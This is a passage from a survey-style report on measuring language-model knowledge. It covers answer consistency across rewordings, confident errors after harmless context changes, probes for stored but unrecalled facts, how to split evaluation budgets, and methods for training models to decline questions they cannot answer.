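Reasoning can also change how consistently models answer a question correctly across wordings. Turning it on in six Qwen3 models raised the average share of GSM8K questions they got right in every wording from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, it lowered that share from 51.6% to 40.6%, although accuracy on the original wordings fell by only 3 points. For Qwen3-8B, testing only the original MMLU wordings would have shown a 6.2-point gain in accuracy and missed a 4.4-point drop in the share of questions it got right in every wording.

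### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that adding a few harmless sentences before a question, without changing the question itself, can turn a steady right answer into a confident wrong one. For each model, they chose factual questions that it got right in one greedy answer and in five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They then put a short passage before each question and decoded greedily again. One passage is a childlike request for help with a big school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions and Bob tries his best.

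Some of the right answers became wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the models were of these errors using the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the threshold.

That range depends on the thresholds, some of which were low. For the base version of Mistral 7B with the school-project passage, the threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. The instruction-tuned version is a stronger example because about 20% of its errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more.

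The confident errors also tended to occur on the same questions with both passages. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of questions in both sets of confident errors divided by the number in either. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of the model's errors of the same size. Across the six models and two question sets, the overlap ranged from 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% by chance. Random noise can't explain this, but the overlap doesn't require a special kind of error, because a question that gets a confident answer after one passage will probably get one after the other, whether right or wrong.

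The objection about changed questions applies more to the story of Alice and Bob than to the school-project passage. A model that continues the story has some reason to answer as a mediocre student would, and a wrong answer might suit the story. The school-project passage gives no such reason. Simhi and colleagues also removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because they might have been correct answers in another form, so careless grading is unlikely to explain the rest.

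All the models were from 2024 and fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for current models. Still, a model that answered correctly six times out of six could answer wrongly after a change of context. This is one reason to define knowledge over several phrasings, as the next section discusses.

### Nine versions of a legal question

American judges often interpret a legal text by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In 2024, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked language models such questions, including what "landscaping" means. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much the answers depend on the form of the question. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked whether the policy covered each loss. One scenario turned on whether a satellite navigation system damaged in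 a crash counts as a car "accessory".

Each scenario came with nine versions of the question. Some swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Others offered two lettered options, in one order or the other. The researchers took each judgment from the probabilities of the first token, so random sampling did not affect it. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one version produced "covered" and at least one produced "not covered".

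A model can produce that number without changing its reply. If it always says "yes" and always picks option A, its replies amount to "covered" in five of the versions and "not covered" in the other four, whatever the scenario. The instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, and it answered "covered" every time to the plain yes-or-no question. The cause was probably a fixed preference for certain words. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) cancel out this kind of preference by also asking each question in a logically reversed form and combining the two results.

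GPT-4 was much more consistent. It gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 scenarios, but in all nine versions for only five scenarios.

Purushothama and colleagues kept the literal content of the nine versions as constant as they could, but logically equivalent questions can differ in difficulty. They acknowledge that "do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people too. Four of the versions, three of them involving disagreement or negation, accounted for 67% of the judgments that went against a model's majority. The judgments on the other five versions all agreed in only 33% of cases, so the awkward questions explain just part of the inconsistency.

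Most of the 15 models had little or no training beyond pretraining and instruction tuning, and several were very small. Purushothama and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, though its judgments still didn't match people's well. The original result is a good reason to distrust a single query to an older model, but it is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

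### Dividing a budget between wordings and samples

An evaluator with a fixed number of calls has to divide them among questions, wordings and repeated samples. Suppose there are N questions, each with W wordings of its own, and the model answers every wording R times. The squared standard error of the average accessibility is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(A) + \frac{V_w}{W} + \frac{V_s}{WR}\right)$$

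where $V_w$ is the variance due to wording and $V_s$ the variance due to sampling, both averaged over questions. A new question reduces all three terms, a new wording reduces the last two, and a repeated sample reduces only the last. New questions therefore remain the best use of calls, a rule that *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also derives for a fixed number of responses spread over independent prompts.

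When an evaluator has no more questions to add, or cares about particular ones, extra calls are more useful for rewording a question than for repeating it. The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated accessibility of one question, based on the variances calculated above for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA.

| Wordings | Samples of each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 points |
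| 1 | 5 | 24 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 23 points |
| 5 | 1 | 13 points |

Five answers to five wordings give a better estimate than any number of answers to one.

Many evaluators vary the instructions around the questions instead of the questions themselves. A set of instructions that suits a model raises its results on every question, so adding questions doesn't average this effect away. Messing (2026) measured the effect on 200 MMLU questions with four sets of instructions in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, and found that it was small. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and differences related to the instructions made up 2.7% of the variance in the overall score, compared with about 80% for differences between questions.

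Even so, repeating the same prompt was inefficient. Asking every question three times with the same instructions gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of asking new questions first and then switching to new instructions. Asking each question once with one set of instructions worked well until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. Continuing with other instructions eventually reduced that error by about half.

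Messing also shows that the measured effect of the instructions depends heavily on which versions count as equivalent. A fifth set of instructions left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it under a rule that all versions must keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. Including it, with the unfinished responses marked wrong, would have raised the share of variance related to the instructions from 2.7% to 70%.

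How to divide the calls also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company whose software always sends the same prompt should sample that prompt repeatedly, because its customers will only see answers to that prompt. An evaluator of a public chatbot should spread the calls over many wordings. For rare failures, the earlier limit of 0.3% on an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples holds only for the prompt sampled. If the evaluator instead samples one answer to each of 1,000 independently chosen wordings and a harmful answer never appears, the same limit applies to its average probability across wordings, though some wordings could still produce it often.

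With only one answer per wording, an evaluator can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the wording or from random sampling. Separating the two takes at least four calls per question, with two or more samples from each of at least two wordings. The evaluator can then measure how often answers disagree across wordings and how often they disagree within the same wording. Half the difference between these rates estimates the variance due to wording. A random subset of the questions is usually enough to decide how to use the remaining calls.

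Evaluators limited to the number of calls in a single run of the benchmark can ask two wordings of a random half of the questions, a design that Faghih and colleagues tested. On the four benchmarks with 600 or more questions, its estimates of average accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 were within 5 points of their values on the full data at least 95% of the time for every model. On TruthfulQA, which had 235 questions left after halving, the average still met this standard for every model, but Access@2 and Reliable@2 met it for only about half the models. On MATH-500, which had 53 questions left, even ordinary accuracy did not meet it for most models.

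## Where a model's knowledge ends

If a model answers a question correctly every time, across many wordings of the question, we can reasonably say it knows the answer. A success rate of 0 is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it and still give a different answer. More samples help only up to a point, so researchers have also looked for stored facts in other ways.

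### Four grades of knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how often a model got them right. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, simple questions about people, places and works. They put four worked examples before each question because base models need examples to pick up the format. For each question, they used ten random sets of examples and collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5 with each set.

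| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues used the scheme to test a common worry that teaching a model new facts after pretraining makes it more likely to state falsehoods. They fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on others. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If they stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned hardly any of them. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all but had become worse at facts it used to get right. A model trained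 only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly when training stopped at the peak, and 55.8% after 50 passes.

Training on maybe-known facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6% compared with 40.5% for highly known facts, mainly because the model got better at other maybe-known facts.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, applied a three-category version to Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. In almost every set-up, more facts dropped to a lower category than rose to a higher one. Adding facts the model already knew to the training data reduced the damage.

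The scheme measures knowledge least well at its lower end, because a temperature of 0.5 makes rare answers much rarer. If a correct answer has a probability of 1% at temperature 1 and a single rival has the other 99%, the correct answer's probability falls to about 0.01% at temperature 0.5. A set of 160 samples will then miss it 98% of the time, and the scheme will classify the fact as unknown.

"Weakly known" has the opposite problem, because it can count lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that guesses right 2% of the time has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 160 samples. One published example asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and the samples included "musician" and, correctly, "journalist". This looks more like going through a list of professions than remembering something about McGrew.

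The model could hardly ever produce the facts classed as unknown. It answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, whichever category of facts Gekhman and colleagues had trained it on. But a network can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

### Correct answers that never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong.

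They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Take every pair made of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let S be any score that can be computed from the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A model has full knowledge of a fact, according to S, when K is 1. The definition covers all paraphrases of a question, but the experiment used only one wording per question to save computing time.

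The value of K depends on the choice of S. Three of the four scores in the experiment were external, meaning they used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would confirm the answer as correct. The fourth, internal score came from a classifier applied to the network's hidden state, the numbers inside the model after it had processed a question and an answer. If the internal score gives a higher K than any external one, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

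One example is a question to Gemma about which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Ranking by probability put three of the eight pairs in the right order, so K was 0.375. Asking the model to confirm each answer gave 0.625. The classifier ordered all eight pairs correctly.

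Over all the questions, K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, with the classifier than with the best external score. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

When the correct answer was missing from the samples, Gekhman and colleagues added it to the candidates by hand. On 9% of all questions, the classifier then ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Such an answer probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample, as an earlier section showed. The share fell to 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the added answer a probability below 1%.

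These facts were almost useless in practice. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, the most common answer among 1,000 samples on 22.0%, and the classifier's top-ranked sample on 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the classifier would have reached 32.0%.

### Does the classifier supply the knowledge?

The classifier had little opportunity to learn test answers that the model lacked, even though it was trained on labelled facts. It was linear, so it only multiplied each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and added up the results. It learned from one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, chosen to avoid overlap with the test facts. It could not have learned the name of a test subject's spouse, for example, from questions about other people's marriages. Training on half as many questions worked almost as well.

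The classifier seems to have learned more than a general preference for answers the model considers likely. If it had learned only that, it would have ranked the never-sampled answers near the bottom. Its training data made that preference easy to learn, since the right answers were the model's greedy ones and the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature.

Luck probably explains few of the classifier's successes. Judging by the number of graded answers, each model gave roughly 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse. A random ranking of that many candidates would put the right one first about once in 200 questions, but the classifier did so on about one in six of the questions that the model always got wrong (9% out of 56%). Some of these successes may still be educated guesses. For instance, if the model represents a novel as Japanese, the classifier could favour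 Japanese names even if the model hasn't stored the author's name. But most of the model's wrong guesses are probably plausible in the same way, so this clue would rarely be enough to single out the right answer.

The word "hidden" is easier to dispute. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, but the experiment tested only three. Of those, asking the model to confirm an answer always worked best, and it worked especially well with Llama, which is why Llama's gap was so small. A better verification prompt might close more of the gap. The models also answered without reasoning first.

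Reinforcement learning provides evidence that doesn't rely on a classifier. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, rewarding each correct answer. They removed every test question about a fact in the training data, so training could not supply the test answers. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

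They had also sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Among the questions the models had got wrong with greedy decoding, the trained models answered about 84% correctly when at least 65 of the 128 samples had been right, about 52% when 9 to 16 had been, and 6% to 13% when none had been. With 256 samples, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training had brought out, so most of these facts had very low probabilities but could still be sampled.

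Some of the improvement may come from better guessing and from learning what kind of answer the questions call for. But accuracy also rose when Yang and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on another, except in tests involving SimpleQA, a very hard set on which training brought no meaningful gain. Repeated sampling was no substitute for training, since the most common of 32 answers was only slightly more accurate than one greedy answer. First-Token Cueing, which supplies the start of the correct answer, also led models to give correct answers they had failed to produce, though some of those were probably guesses.

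### Stored but not recalled

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of most commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only text to test for stored facts. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered ten questions about each fact, eight times per question at temperature 1, with and without reasoning first (which they call thinking). Another model graded the more than four million answers.

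Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored, or "encoded", the fact. Both give the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model continues the text in one and answers a question about what comes next in the other. Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without that context. Two are direct questions, which ask for the fact in the same direction as the article, and two ask for it in reverse. Each pair has one formal and one natural phrasing. For example, one fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The direct questions ask for the bassist, and the reverse questions ask for the band. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions.

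Let g be the share of a model's answers to a question that are correct, leaving out the few that the grader could not mark as clearly right or wrong. The definitions are then:

$$\text{encoded: } g > 0.5 \text{ on at least one of the two questions with context}$$

$$\text{known: } g > 0.5 \text{ on all four questions without context}$$

Encoding is always measured without letting the model think, so that it can't work out the answer from other facts. The table gives the results for six of the models as percentages of all facts. The last three columns divide up the encoded facts.

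| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without thinking. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded fewer. Larger Gemma 3 models encoded many more facts than smaller ones, but also had more that they could not recall.

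The strongest models missed rare facts mainly because they failed to recall them, not because they hadn't encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without a thinking step, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Nearly every model also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, where the models only had to recognize the answer.

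In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. The questions need no chain of deductions, which is consistent with this conclusion.

### What the context and the threshold hide

The context might give away the answer instead of helping the model recall it. A hundred words about a band narrow down who its bassist could be, even for a model that has never seen the article. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that were hard to guess and did not appear in the context. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that most answers can't be taken directly from the text. But a stronger model is better at guessing from the same clues, so the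 small model's failures don't rule out guessing by GPT-5. A sharper test would use articles about events after a model's training data ended. Any fact that still counted as encoded would then have to come from the context.

The test for encoding is also easier to pass than the test for knowing. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two questions, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four others. Suppose its success rate is 0.6 on all six questions. It then has a 59% chance of passing any one question, which requires at least five correct answers out of eight. The fact counts as encoded with a probability of 83% and as known with a probability of 12%. In 73% of cases, the result would be "encoded but not known", even though the model recalls the fact equally well with and without the context.

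How much this matters depends on how steady the answers are. The appendix on sample size shows that eight samples are enough to estimate the share of questions passed. When the researchers resampled the answers, that share varied by less than about half a point either way. The eight answers to a given question may still have disagreed, because questions wrongly counted as passed can offset those wrongly counted as failed.

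A separate, more informative check used stricter thresholds. At 0.99, every gradable answer to a question has to be correct, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. When given the context, they must usually have been right eight times out of eight, so chance passes can't explain the high encoding figures. Recall failures mattered more at stricter thresholds, so for some of the facts that counted as known at 0.5, the models answered correctly only most of the time.

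Requiring correct answers in both directions also has a large effect. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9%, both reverse questions on 74%, and all four on about 65%. These figures imply that it failed in both directions on only about 8%. Most of the encoded facts counted as ones it couldn't recall were therefore facts it could recall in one direction, such as naming the bassist but not the band.

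Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and natural phrasings in any of 104 tests. But these tests compared overall pass rates, which can stay the same while many individual results change, as the previous section showed.

The threshold also gives the same failing result to a question the model answers correctly four times out of eight and one where it gives the same wrong answer all eight times.

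Some of the recovery through thinking would occur on any second attempt. Suppose a model always passes three of the four questions and has a success rate of 0.5 on the last. It fails the first test 64% of the time, and when it does, a second set of samples without thinking would still "recover" the fact 36% of the time. The results on steadiness suggest that thinking does more than provide a second attempt. For models trained to reason, it increased both the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time and the number they answered correctly at least once. Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer.

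### Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers also use success rates to teach models when to decline to answer. In the simplest method, they ask a model a set of training questions and check its answers against a key. They then create training examples, using the correct answer as the target for questions the model got right and "I don't know" for those it got wrong. Fine-tuning on these examples should teach the model to decline similar questions it has not seen.

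In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model with "I don't know" as the target answer for facts that their scheme had marked as unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong after fine-tuning on the real answers to the best stopping point. Relabelling also prevented most of the damage from long training.

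A single answer is a poor basis for these labels. If a model's success rate on a question is 0.5, chance decides whether the question counts as known. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that samples ten answers and keeps only questions with ten right or ten wrong. For a model that follows the Beta curve at 50% accuracy, that would discard about 65% of the questions. The paper's own method trains a classifier on the model's hidden states and keeps the quarter of the questions on which the classifier is most certain. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, this method scored 77.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of answering and declining correctly, compared with 74.4 for the simple method.

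With an answer key, a question that the model consistently gets wrong is correctly labeled as unknown. Ten identical wrong answers and ten different ones both count as failures, so the model learns to decline in both cases. Some methods don't need a key because they use semantic entropy or another measure of uncertainty to decide what the model knows. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the question counts as known. Fine-tuning then reinforces the error if the training target is the model's own answer.

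*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) compared labels from an answer key with labels from the model's own confidence, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It measured confidence from the token probabilities of one greedy answer rather than from repeated samples. When confidence was low, the training target was "I'm not sure". Otherwise it was the model's own answer, right or wrong. Before training, 44.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were wrong. Of the answers it still gave after training, 14.9% were wrong with answer-key labels and 16.4% with confidence labels. The paper found no detectable difference between the two kinds of label for any of the six models.

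That is surprising, since only the key can identify confident errors. A likely reason is that the key identifies them only for the training questions. To decline a new question, the model has to recognize that it would answer wrongly, which it can't learn to do if its confident errors look the same internally as its confident right answers. The classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained on middle layers could partly distinguish the two, so some signal exists, but this kind of fine-tuning may not teach the model to use it.

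Both methods also made the models decline to answer far too often. With confidence labels, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 38% of the questions, so its right answers fell from about 56% of all questions to 32%. Asaria and colleagues call confident errors the main remaining problem and put them at 36% of all items. That figure must come from a setting where the models answered much more often, because wrong answers made up only 2% to 7% of all items in the main comparison.

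Reinforcement learning can build the decision into the reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs w and declining earns 0, answering a question with success rate q is worthwhile on average when

$$q - w(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

*TruthRL* (2025) sets w, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 1. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right, whatever the mix of questions. If w is 3, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model does best by always guessing, and *KARL* (2026) reports that such a reward eliminated declining. *TruthRL* also tried giving a reward of 1 for declining questions judged to be beyond the model's knowledge, but the simpler reward generally worked better.

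For a stably wrong fact, q is 0 and the model should always decline, but training often can't teach it to. GRPO, the method described earlier, compares each response with the average of its group. If all eight responses in a group give the same wrong answer, each scores −1, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. If one of the eight declines, the average is −0.875, and the update favours declining. But if the model declines the question only 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups will include a refusal. According to *KARL*, groups made up only of wrong answers and refusals supply most of the signal for learning to decline. Training therefore works fastest on questions that the model already sometimes declines.

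A separate component can make the decision instead. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on Qwen3-14B in October 2026. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains. A trained selector, which checks the model's answers and decides which ones to release, did better than a cut-off based on the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. That is roughly 11 more right answers per 100 questions, with no more wrong ones. On an open version of Natural Questions, the selector also beat the cut-off, but it lost more points for errors than it gained for right answers, so declining every question would have scored higher.
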